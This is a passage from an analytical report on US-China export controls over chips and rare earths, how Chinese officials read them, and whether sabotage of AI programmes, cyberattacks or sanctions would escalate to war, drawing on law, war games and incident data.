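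China answered on 9 October with its broadest controls yet. They covered five more rare earths, refining equipment, artificial diamonds, and some batteries and graphite. One rule required companies outside China to get a Chinese licence before selling certain goods to a third country, even if Chinese rare earths made up only 0.1% of their value. China would in principle refuse licences for military uses, and would decide case by case on materials for making advanced chips or for AI research with military potential. Another rule barred Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare earth mines, refineries or magnet makers without permission, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 explains in *川習APEC峰會鋪路*.

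China had adopted the method of the American foreign direct product rule, which controls foreign goods made with American technology. A chip plant in Taiwan or South Korea might have needed permission from both the American and Chinese governments. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and export controls on critical software, both starting on 1 November.

| American step | Chinese answer | Time between them |
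|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first AI chip rule | Licences for gallium and germanium | 9 months |
| 2 December 2024: limits on memory for AI chips | Ban on selling several minerals to the United States | 1 day |
| 2 April 2025: worldwide tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| 30 September 2025: affiliates rule | Controls on goods made outside China | 9 days |

China must have prepared most of these measures in advance, since ministries can't write such rules in a day. The speed therefore shows that both governments had further steps ready and were willing to use them. Each Chinese response also went further than the one before. But China imposed the April licence requirements, which did the most damage, in response to tariffs. Until then, it had answered American technology restrictions only with measures that American industry could mostly work around.

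### What each side gave up at Busan

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and reached a deal. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says China would suspend its October controls and its retaliatory tariffs, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would cut its tariffs by 10 percentage points and suspend the affiliates rule for a year. Both sides also suspended port fees on each other's ships. The threatened 100% tariff never took effect, as TVB News reported in *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025). In November China also suspended its December 2024 ban on mineral sales for a year.

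*BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the United States as suspending the affiliates rule in exchange for relief from China's rare earth controls. On that reading, China got the United States to suspend a technology restriction without using or threatening force. The concession was small, because the rule had been in effect for only about six weeks and the United States kept its main chip controls. China also gave up little, since some of its October rules had not yet taken effect and it kept the April licensing requirements that had closed factories.

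The two governments also described the deal differently. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals, amounting to the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* lists this among several concessions that went beyond what the two sides had otherwise announced. A year later, in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said China's general licensing requirements and its ban on sales to the American military were still in place.

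### What happened when the suspensions ran out

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to extend their truce, but only until January, and China's controls did not return. AlterNet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned the same month that the controls could return automatically and halt production of everything from smartphones to F-35 fighter jets.

| Suspended measure | Imposed by | Suspension now ends |
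|---|---|---|
| October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and diamonds | China | 10 January 2027 |
| December 2024 ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | China | 27 January 2027 |
| Trade restrictions on listed American companies | China | January 2027 |
| Extra 24% tariff on American goods | China | January 2027 |
| Affiliates rule | United States | 10 January 2027 |
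| Port fees on the other country's ships | Both | 9–10 January 2027 |

China's restrictions on American companies include export controls on 16 of them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). A separate list bars 11 companies from trading with China or investing there. BIS gave no policy reason when it extended its own suspension in November 2026.

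Between the first Chinese extensions and the last, the United States took two steps that strained the truce. On 16 November it restricted the rental of AI chips to Chinese companies abroad. China's commerce ministry said this violated the two presidents' understanding and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension of the ban on gallium and the other minerals by two months, though it could have retaliated just by letting the ban return on 28 November. The next day the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, though officials had indicated that total tariffs would stay within the agreed limit.

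The amount of rare earths delivered under the truce is less clear. In October the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that rare earths were arriving, but more slowly and in smaller amounts than agreed. He partly blamed Chinese bureaucracy, according to The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance*. On 6 November American officials told China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, that China had to meet its rare earth commitments, The Business Times reported in *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*.

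An unnamed think tank cited by 聯合新聞網 in *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* claims that Chinese rare earth exports to the United States fell by 75% in the year after Busan. That can't be true of magnets if the figures in *US-China-Handelsfrieden*, a German market report, are correct. It says that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets from January to August 2026 and that 9.6% went to the United States. That is about 500 tonnes a month, more than ten times the amount in May 2025. If American purchases had fallen by 75%, the United States would previously have been taking almost 40% of China's magnet exports, about three times its usual share. The think tank may have counted only metals and compounds, or only the scarcer heavy rare earths. But 9.6% was the lowest share on record, so American buyers were still doing worse than others.

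### Why the escalation stopped

*US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*, a Bloomberg article on the November chip rule published by NDTV Profit, describes a tacit bargain in which China's leverage leads Washington to hold off on new technology restrictions while Beijing lets minerals flow. The June and October deals fit this account, because each came soon after China had cut supplies or threatened to. The November rule fits it poorly, because the United States tightened chip controls while it still depended on Chinese rare earths, though American officials presented the rule as closing loopholes rather than adding restrictions.

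The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman offer a broader explanation, which they call weaponised interdependence. A country that controls a choke point in a global network can cut other countries off from that network. The United States long controlled most of these choke points, but China has found its own and built a legal system to exploit them. Once each country can stop the other's factories, both have reason to hold back. This explains why they suspended measures together, and why the worst threats of October 2025 lasted only three weeks.

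Daniel Drezner's theory of sanctions helps explain why the United States and China conceded so little at Busan. He argues that governments that expect future conflict with each other are quick to impose sanctions but slow to give in to them, because a concession today could weaken them in the next dispute. The two governments mostly suspended recent rules and kept the power to restore them at short notice.

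Several observers of the November 2026 extension put more weight on politics. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, thinks Trump's support for Jensen Huang reassured Beijing that the president himself still favoured selling technology to China. The Straits Times points out that Xi wants stable relations before a party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks Beijing is keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce, and retains a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington goes further. His account best explains why China objected strongly to the chip rule and then did nothing. It also suggests that Beijing values threatening export controls more than imposing them, since every real shortage gives foreign companies a reason to find other suppliers.

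These explanations can all be partly true, and one episode can't show how much each mattered. The same two presidents made every important decision in it, and another pair might have let the October threats take effect. The two economies also depended heavily on each other, as the American and Soviet economies never did. The episode shows that a nuclear power can answer technology denial with economic pressure and get something in return, which makes force less necessary. It is weaker evidence that such exchanges stay safe. The two countries were not in a military crisis at the time, and a similar cut-off during a confrontation over Taiwan could look like preparation for war, especially as China already refuses to supply these materials to the American military.

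### How long the leverage lasts

Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have everything it needed within ten months, but his defence department seems less confident. From 1 January 2027, the department is supposed to stop buying Chinese critical minerals except in rare cases. It has told contractors that it will grant exceptions, according to Interfax's *США оставят исключения в запрете минерального сырья из Китая* (2026), a Russian account of a Bloomberg report. The contractors had warned that they could not otherwise supply missiles, munitions and engines needed for the conflict with Iran.

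The largest American project belongs to MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest in the company and to guarantee it a minimum price for ten years, to protect it from the cheap Chinese supplies that had helped to ruin Molycorp. MP plans to raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year with a new factory, which it expected to open in 2028. In 2026 the United States was buying magnets directly from China at a rate of about 6,000 tonnes a year. The new plants could replace those purchases by around 2030, if they open on time and reach full output.

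Replacing Chinese dysprosium and terbium will probably take longer. Lynas began separating small amounts of both in Malaysia in 2025, becoming the first company in years to do so commercially outside China. American companies also import many magnets inside finished motors and electronics, and American allies need far more magnets than MP can make. China exported magnets at a rate of almost 63,000 tonnes a year in 2026, more than six times MP's planned capacity.

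A reasonable guess is that China can threaten widespread factory stoppages in the United States until about 2029, and hurt arms makers and other users of heavy rare earths into the early 2030s. Japan's experience suggests that this leverage may last longer, because governments and buyers lose interest in expensive alternatives when Chinese supplies are cheap and plentiful. Chinese gallium may be quicker to replace, since producers can extract gallium from the ore that aluminium refineries already process.

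China is working to a similar schedule to end its own dependence. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong says China's priority is to wean itself off the United States within two to three years. If Farrell and Newman are right that mutual dependence restrains both governments, each will have less reason for restraint as its own programme succeeds. The side that expects to lose its leverage first also has a reason to use it early. Two-month truces do little to change that, because neither government can rely on the other's supplies beyond the next few orders.

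## How Chinese officials and experts read the chip controls

Whether Beijing keeps answering chip controls with mineral controls depends partly on what its leaders think the chip controls are for. If they see the controls as a bargaining piece, they can hope to negotiate their removal, but if they see a plan to keep China weak, they will expect worse to come, an expectation that Copeland's theory treats as dangerous. The evidence of their views is mostly speeches, ministry statements and comments by experts in a censored press, so it is useful to compare these with how Beijing handles the American chips it may legally buy.

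### Official statements

On 6 March 2023, five months after the first American chip rule, Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech* (Wong, Zhai and Areddy, 2023) notes that he had generally avoided criticising the United States directly in public.

Xi was reviewing the five years since the 2017 party congress for business people in a political advisory body, and the official Chinese account of the speech does not mention chips. He also named the pandemic and a weakening economy among the country's difficulties. He wanted this audience to put aside its worries and invest, which gave him a reason to blame other countries for some of China's difficulties.

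He also predicted that the dangers facing China would only become more numerous and more severe. Despite this pessimism, he mostly advised patience. He told his listeners to stay calm and seek progress from a stable position, and asked private companies to do more for technological self-reliance. He also urged his listeners to "dare to struggle", a party slogan that covers political and economic effort and does not necessarily mean fighting.

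The next day the foreign minister, Qin Gang, warned more bluntly of potential conflict. Michigan Public's *China accuses U.S. of containment and warns of potential conflict* (2023) reports both remarks. Qin was talking about the whole relationship, which had soured further a month earlier when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

By 2026 the ministries had standard language for responding to the controls, which they made stronger or milder depending on events. On 4 June the commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and asked it to correct its mistakes, but made no threats. When a reporter asked on 11 November about calls in Congress for tighter chip limits, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied only that China's position was consistent, according to 第一财经's *美官员呼吁收紧对中国获取先进AI芯片的限制，外交部回应* (2026).

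The rule on rented chips came out five days later, and Chinese officials' tone changed at once. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports that Guo called the rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked to return to settling differences through consultation. It complained that the rule went against the two presidents' agreement, which suggests that it still thought the agreement was worth keeping.

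The most carefully considered official text is China's five-year plan, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, adopted in March 2026. In the plan's passage on the outside world (printed by northnews.cn, 2026), the government describes a growing threat from "hegemonism and power politics", rising protectionism and fiercer rivalry between great powers, without naming the United States. It also describes a shifting balance of power and many favourable conditions for China to shape its surroundings. Nothing in the passage resembles the outlook of Japan's leaders in 1941, who saw their position getting worse by the month.

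### What experts think Washington wants

The trade expert in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* takes one of the darker views of US aims. In May 2025 the US government published guidance warning companies around the world against using Huawei's AI chips. The expert thought that, besides cutting off supplies to companies like Huawei, Washington wanted to shrink the market for their products and restrict the wider industry around Chinese AI models.

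Zhou Mi, a senior researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, had a narrower objection to the same guidance. In an interview with Li (2025), in *Trade experts*, Zhou argued that export controls exist to restrict a country's own technology, so using them against other countries' products was illogical. Five months later China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell some goods containing Chinese rare earths, so Beijing evidently cared more about opposing the guidance than about the principle Zhou had cited.

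Other experts see less of a plan behind the controls. Chen Hong, who directs the Institute of Country and Region Studies at East China Normal University, told Global Times that the November 2026 rule was hasty and came from domestic political pressure and power struggles between departments. His account has some support, since BIS wrote the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, believes officials in Beijing see it the same way. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, she argues that this gives them a reason to stay close to Trump, who might restrain the other factions.

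Attributing the controls to a faction in American domestic politics is reassuring in the short run, because China can work around a faction. It is less reassuring over several years, because Trump has two years left in office and, if the controls do come from domestic politics, no Chinese concession would reliably end them.

He Weiwen, a senior fellow at the Center for China and Globalization, treats the rule as a new source of friction that the two governments can manage. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he calls trade an anchor for the relationship and says the United States should take the first concrete steps. His position is consistent with Zhao Minghao's view that Beijing is keeping the AI dispute separate from the trade truce.

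A third group thinks the controls have done China some good. A text on the website of Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, says they gave Chinese chipmaking "an important boost". In December 2024, BIS blacklisted 140 more companies. Industry insiders and experts interviewed for *Four Things to Know About How the U.S.’ Chip Controls Will Impact* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expected this to do limited harm and possibly speed up progress on advanced technology.

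China's chip industry had sounded much less confident when Japan and the Netherlands prepared to join the controls. CNAS's *China’s Chip Industry Dismayed by Multilateral Export Controls* (2023) describes a statement by the China Semiconductor Industry Association warning of grave damage to the country's chipmakers. The association had a reason to stress the harm, because it hoped to dissuade the two governments. But its members also had the most to lose and knew the machines they would have to do without.

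### Whether the controls caused self-reliance

China wanted to make its own chips before the controls began. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, by Gregory Allen, gives the early dates in the table.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | China announces more than $100 billion in subsidies for its chip industry |
| 2015 | The Made in China 2025 plan calls for replacing most imported chips in key industries |
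| 2018–2019 | The United States sanctions the Chinese technology companies ZTE and Huawei |
| 2022 | The United States restricts AI chips and the tools to make them |
| By 2025 | Beijing has told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers |

Allen concludes that the controls didn't spoil any realistic chance of persuading China to drop its plan, because none remained by 2022. The plan predates the controls, so they can't have created the aim behind it. But China might have pursued that aim less successfully without them, because success also depended on Chinese companies wanting Chinese chips.

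According to the Tsinghua text, China's efforts to make more advanced chips had little success before the sanctions, and even Huawei preferred to buy its best chips from established foreign producers. Allen's own evidence supports this. Researchers at Georgetown University examined 21,088 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, five years after Made in China 2025 was launched, and every purchase of AI chips in them specified an American product.

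The American restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers the customers that government plans had failed to bring them. Allen agrees that China "doubled down" after the sanctions on ZTE and Huawei. Shivakumar finds in *Balancing the ledger* (2024) that China increased its investment again under the newer controls, even as those controls cut it off from equipment it needed.

It is harder to tell how much of the later spending resulted from the controls. CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls* says it has been difficult to determine how Chinese companies and planners reacted to each new layer of rules. The AI boom would have raised spending on chips even without the controls.

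Ending the controls now would probably not reverse China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that Beijing knows Washington could cut off its access at any time, and that a pause in the restrictions does not change this expectation. He concludes that strict controls would add little to the drive but would still slow China's AI. But if Chinese leaders will expect a cut-off whatever Washington does, the United States can't easily calm them by selling more chips.

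### Turning down chips that Washington would sell

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia suggests that Bresnick is right about the expectation. James dates the pattern to the summer of 2025, when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 soon after Washington allowed its sale again. After Trump approved sales of the H200, Beijing went months without approving purchases.

After resisting purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese government relented a little in July 2026. Companies had to tell it how many H200s they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so 200,000 of them would have added only about 7% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute that April.

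The rationing reflects how Chinese companies use each kind of chip. Goel explains in *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* that they increasingly run finished models on domestic chips, but most still need Nvidia's for training. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* think that Beijing wants to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. Beijing is also pushing chipmakers towards self-sufficiency. Bresnick reports that officials have told Chinese chip plants to buy half of their tools from domestic suppliers.

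By limiting purchases of American chips, Beijing gives up computing power now so that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still have customers when the next ban comes. A government that expected the American supply to last would have less reason to do this. In Copeland's formula, Beijing is acting as though the chance of a cut-off were high.

There are other explanations. Governments often protect young industries even when they trust their foreign suppliers. Chinese officials may sincerely fear that Nvidia's chips contain a hidden means of control. They may also be refusing the chips to bargain for better ones, since the H200 is at least two generations behind Nvidia's best. All of these motives would lead to much the same orders to Chinese companies.

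Still, the rationing is hard to reconcile with panic. If Chinese leaders believed that AGI would arrive within two years and decide the balance of power, and that Washington might soon stop sales, they should have taken every H200 they could get, since the chips would keep working after a ban. Beijing instead held most of them at the border to protect an industry that will need years to catch up, which makes sense only if its leaders think they have that long.

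This inference has a weak point, because Beijing let companies use H200s in Hong Kong and rent chips elsewhere. Beijing may have thought its developers could get enough compute abroad. If so, the November rule on renting could make it less willing to refuse chips.

### War and Taiwan

Qin's 2023 warning linked American containment in general to the danger of conflict. The ministries' statements about chips in June and November 2026 did not make that link or mention Taiwan. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he raised Taiwan separately and asked the United States to avoid major disruptions to the relationship. Wu Xinbo, dean of the Institute of International Studies at Fudan University, told Global Times that the Taiwan question bears directly on strategic stability between the two countries. The five-year plan has a separate chapter on Taiwan, which covers the peaceful development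 of relations and reunification.

Among Chinese scholars, Hu Ran comes closer to linking the controls with war, since he thinks the two countries are in the kind of trade spiral that Copeland described. But the claim that chips could trigger an attack on Taiwan is easier to find among American critics of the controls, such as Paul Triolo. Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that officials in Beijing certainly know the theory that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, but have probably not thought through what it would mean. This weakens his warning for now, because the motive he fears may not exist yet. It could appear quickly if Chinese leaders came to take the theory as seriously as some Americans do.

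Beijing has threatened only economic measures over the chip controls. Its silence about war is weak evidence that it isn't planning one, but it is some evidence, because Beijing openly refuses to rule out force over Taiwan and so is willing to threaten war when it thinks the stakes are high enough. But a threat of war over chips would help the Americans who want tighter controls, so leaders who privately saw a connection between the controls and war would have good reason not to say so.

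### How far to believe the words

Chen, Wu and He all spoke to Global Times, a Communist Party-controlled newspaper that has no reason to print experts who think the government is mishandling the dispute. Its coverage also mixes two messages that don't fit together well. In one article, Guo accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, and unnamed experts assured readers that the new rule would not curb China's progress in AI. The accusation may put pressure on Washington, while the reassurance helps morale at home.

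Statements made before the controls, or never meant for publication, are more trustworthy than public statements made since. A 2018 Tsinghua University report quoted by Allen called chips the one physical basis of the AI industry and summed this up as "No chip, no AI". DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng made a similar point in his leaked remarks about how few chips Huawei could supply. Both were more pessimistic than the experts who later told reporters that the controls would do limited harm.

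Censorship does not remove all disagreement. Zhang and Welch (2023) translated Chinese commentary on the controls from state and independent media. Some of it explained why China could stay confident, but one writer warned that the country would reach a point of no return if "ignorant wolf-warrior thinking" kept its influence ("wolf-warrior" is a Chinese nickname for aggressive nationalism). At least in early 2023, a writer could publicly blame part of the danger on China's own attitude.

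CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* is more systematic, using government publications and policies from 2018 to 2022, leaders' statements and expert commentary. It also draws on dozens of interviews, but these were with executives from the global chip industry and with American and other government officials. Allen, who also wrote this study, chose the texts he considered noteworthy. That is a sensible way to follow official strategy, but it can't show how common a view is. A poll of the Chinese public would have a different flaw, because respondents might be guarded with a stranger.

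Kuo Yu-jen, who works at a university in Taiwan, beyond the reach of Beijing's censors, thinks the Communist Party's aim at the 2026 summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking" (Head Topics, *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*). His view fits the five-year plan and the rationing of H200s better than it fits the angrier statements. A government that stalls usually expects its position to improve, so it has little reason to start a war now.

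### The AI dialogue

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a channel for reporting incidents. China had long preferred broad rules made through the United Nations, and on 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the new arrangement followed American thinking instead. He still treated the United Nations as the main channel but welcomed direct talks with Washington as part of a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". The Singaporean newspaper Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* adds that China's foreign ministry had said it respected the Trump administration's decision to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

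Chinese leaders have since spoken warmly about cooperation on AI safety. In October the country's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Xi repeated this point to Trump in Shenzhen. The two presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. Xi told Trump only that they should manage the disagreements they could not resolve immediately, which The Straits Times took as a veiled reference to the controls.

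The dialogue has not softened Beijing's position on chips. China's commerce ministry made no threat in June, before the dialogue existed, but threatened countermeasures in November, less than eight weeks after the two sides had agreed to the dialogue. The friendly tone in Shenzhen may have come more from the trade truce and Xi's dealings with Trump, whom he had already met in May and September, than from talks about AI incidents. The presidents' agreements also gave Beijing a new grievance, because both ministries could now describe an American chip rule as a broken promise.

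## Where coercion ends and war begins in law, war games and incident data

So far the United States and China have answered each other's export controls with tariffs, sanctions and more export controls. Either could also damage the other's AI programme without openly going to war, for example by corrupting a training run or cutting off a data centre's power. Such acts are an alternative to preventive attack only if the victim does not treat them as a preventive attack.

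### Why states probe below the threshold

*Mastering the Gray Zone* (2015), by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, describes how states use the gray zone short of war. They pursue large aims through long campaigns of small steps, mostly with non-military tools, and try to stay below the point where they expect an armed response. China's construction of islands in the South China Sea is a standard example.

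The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1960s why such points exist and how states get around them. Enemies who barely communicate can still observe a limit if both find it obvious, and a difference in kind is more obvious than a difference in degree. Two armies can both recognise a rule against using any poison gas, but would argue over a rule that allowed a little. A threat to fight over one big move does not prevent many small ones, which Schelling compared to a child who is told to stay out of the water and begins by dipping in his feet.

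Suppose the victim loses 4 units with each step and would lose 25 by fighting. No single step is worth a war, but seven steps take 28 units, more than a war would. A victim that foresees this may fight over an early step that looks trivial to the other side. Small steps are therefore safe only if the state taking them can guess when the victim will fight.

The state ahead in AI can use the same method. Delaney points out that the United States could enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single increase would give China a clear reason to intervene.

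### Where the law draws its lines

The UN Charter sets two thresholds. Article 2(4) forbids states to use or threaten force against each other, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects, are armed attacks. A state that suffers a lesser use of force may take countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, but may not answer with an armed attack. The United States rejects this distinction and claims a right to defend itself against any unlawful use of force.

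The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of legal experts, applies the same test to hacking. It treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that would count as one. An operation that killed people or wrecked machinery would usually qualify. The experts disagreed about operations that cause serious harm without breaking anything, and France and the Netherlands said in 2019 that these might sometimes qualify. Lawyers would therefore probably disagree about whether a hacker who ruined months of AI training but damaged no equipment had used force.

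Most governments and lawyers think economic pressure is not force. At the conference that drafted the UN Charter in 1945, Brazil proposed extending the ban on force to economic measures, and the other delegates voted it down. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice also found that an American trade embargo did not break the customary rule against intervening in another country's affairs. Chip and mineral controls may violate trade agreements, but they give neither country a legal right to use force.

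| Act against an AI programme | Probable legal status |
|---|---|
| Withholding chips or minerals | Not a use of force |
| Stealing model weights | Not a use of force |
| Corrupting a training run without physical damage | Disputed |
| Wrecking a cooling system by cyberattack | Use of force, and an armed attack if the damage is serious enough |
| Bombing a data centre | Armed attack |

Legal thresholds can still serve as the obvious limits that Schelling had in mind, even though leaders sometimes ignore the law. They work badly when governments disagree about where they lie. A Chinese planner who relied on the court's distinction might expect that wrecking a cooling system would bring no armed response, while American officials believed they had the right to respond with force.

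### Stuxnet as the border case

In June 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm written to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until parts failed, while the operators' screens displayed readings recorded during normal operation. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Journalists traced Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

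The Tallinn experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force, and some thought it amounted to an armed attack. Iran did not reply with armed force. Hackers whom American officials linked to Iran later disrupted the websites of American banks and wiped about 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, though Iran also had other grievances by then, including new sanctions.

Stuxnet is also one of the few known cases in which sabotage may have replaced a preventive attack for a time. According to the journalist David Sanger, one American aim was to convince Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. But Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and kept enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, including Natanz. Sabotage at most helped to postpone an attack, as Bas and Coe's model suggests it might. The 2015 agreement limiting Iran's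 programme, which the United States left in 2018, probably accounts for more of the delay.

China would have more ways to respond than Iran had. Iran had no nuclear weapons and would almost certainly have lost a war with the United States, so it may have held back more because it was weak than because the sabotage was done by cyber means.

A clearer case of substitution came in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump approved air strikes, called them off shortly before they were due, and let a cyberattack on Iranian military computers go ahead. The United States was responding to a single incident, however, rather than trying to stop a programme whose success it feared.

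### The sabotage ladder and its critics

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's ladder runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think it deters states from racing for an AI monopoly, because a state that expects its rivals to wreck the project has little reason to start it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM makes use of an impulse states would have anyway, since no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead.

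The best-known criticism comes from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks the threat lacks credibility because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to strike, and thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence before being attacked might then be able to block an attack. Mazarr fears that the two sides would watch each other with near paranoia and create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

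He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas under MAIM both sides would constantly threaten to strike first.

Delaney collects replies to several of these points. An attacker may not need to hit hundreds of targets, because AI compute is currently very centralised and fairly easy to sabotage. A threat can also deter without a precise trigger. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a member state shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nobody would ever fire. A state that starts with cyberattacks and minor sabotage can also show its rival what it will not tolerate while there is still time to negotiate.

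This last reply works only if the rival understands the sabotage as a warning. A company whose training run fails may blame a bug, in which case the sabotage slows the project but conveys no warning. If the saboteur claims responsibility to make the warning clear, it gives up the deniability that made sabotage safer than an open attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM also requires each country to monitor the other's progress reliably, which is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

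Delaney thinks that if a fearful China did delay the American programme, the United States would back down in 60% of cases. He earlier put the chance of such a delay at 42%, so the chance of MAIM working as intended is about 25%. There is also about a 17% chance that the United States would refuse to accept the sabotage, and it might then move its AI work into hardened facilities or fight. These figures are one researcher's guesses.

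### Retaliation in surveys and games

In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack.

This finding is almost the reverse of the legal test, which depends on the damage rather than the means. Schelling would also have expected it, because hacking and bombing differ in kind. It suggests that the most dangerous step on the ladder is from cyberattack to physical attack, even if the cyberattack does more harm. But the respondents were members of the American public, so their answers can't show how Chinese leaders would react to losing a data centre.

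Schneider also studied six crisis games that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016 for officers and officials. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun. Players hit by cyberattacks did not respond with military force, even when the attacks were severe.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a later set of games that came closer to a controlled experiment. In these games, 580 players managed a crisis between nuclear powers. The researchers varied whether a team could hack its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Teams that feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams that could hack the other side posed the greater danger, because their confidence in the hack encouraged more aggressive attacks on the rival's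 forces. By analogy, a country that had broken into a rival's AI programme might become bolder as well as better informed.

### The record of real incidents

Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness (2014) compiled the known cyber incidents between rival states from 2001 to 2011. They found 111, most of them minor, and only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had used cyber operations against each other. They concluded that states were showing restraint. Even in open war, cyberattacks have not led to a clear pattern of escalation. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov (2019) compared more than 1,800 cyberattacks in the Ukraine conflict between 2013 and 2016 with daily records of violence, and found that the cyberattacks made no discernible difference to the fighting.

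One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. But the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the hacking did not start the fighting.

A clean record reduces the likely danger but can't rule it out. If none of *n* similar and independent incidents led to an armed reply, the highest true rate still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is

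1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For the 111 incidents, the upper limit on the chance of an armed reply is 2.7% per operation. But a state that meant to hold back a rival's AI programme by sabotage would need more than one operation, and at 2.7% each, ten operations would have a 24% chance of provoking at least one armed reply. For six war games without escalation, the upper limit is 39%, so escalation could still be quite frequent even if no game in a small set escalates.

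The incidents may also have been mild because hackers were unable to do more damage. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers could not predict the results with confidence, had to follow complicated secrecy rules, and had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI agents mainly to ease the shortage of experts. If he is right, future operations could do much more damage than those in the datasets, and victims' past restraint will be a poorer guide to how they react.

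### Whether sanctions lead to military disputes

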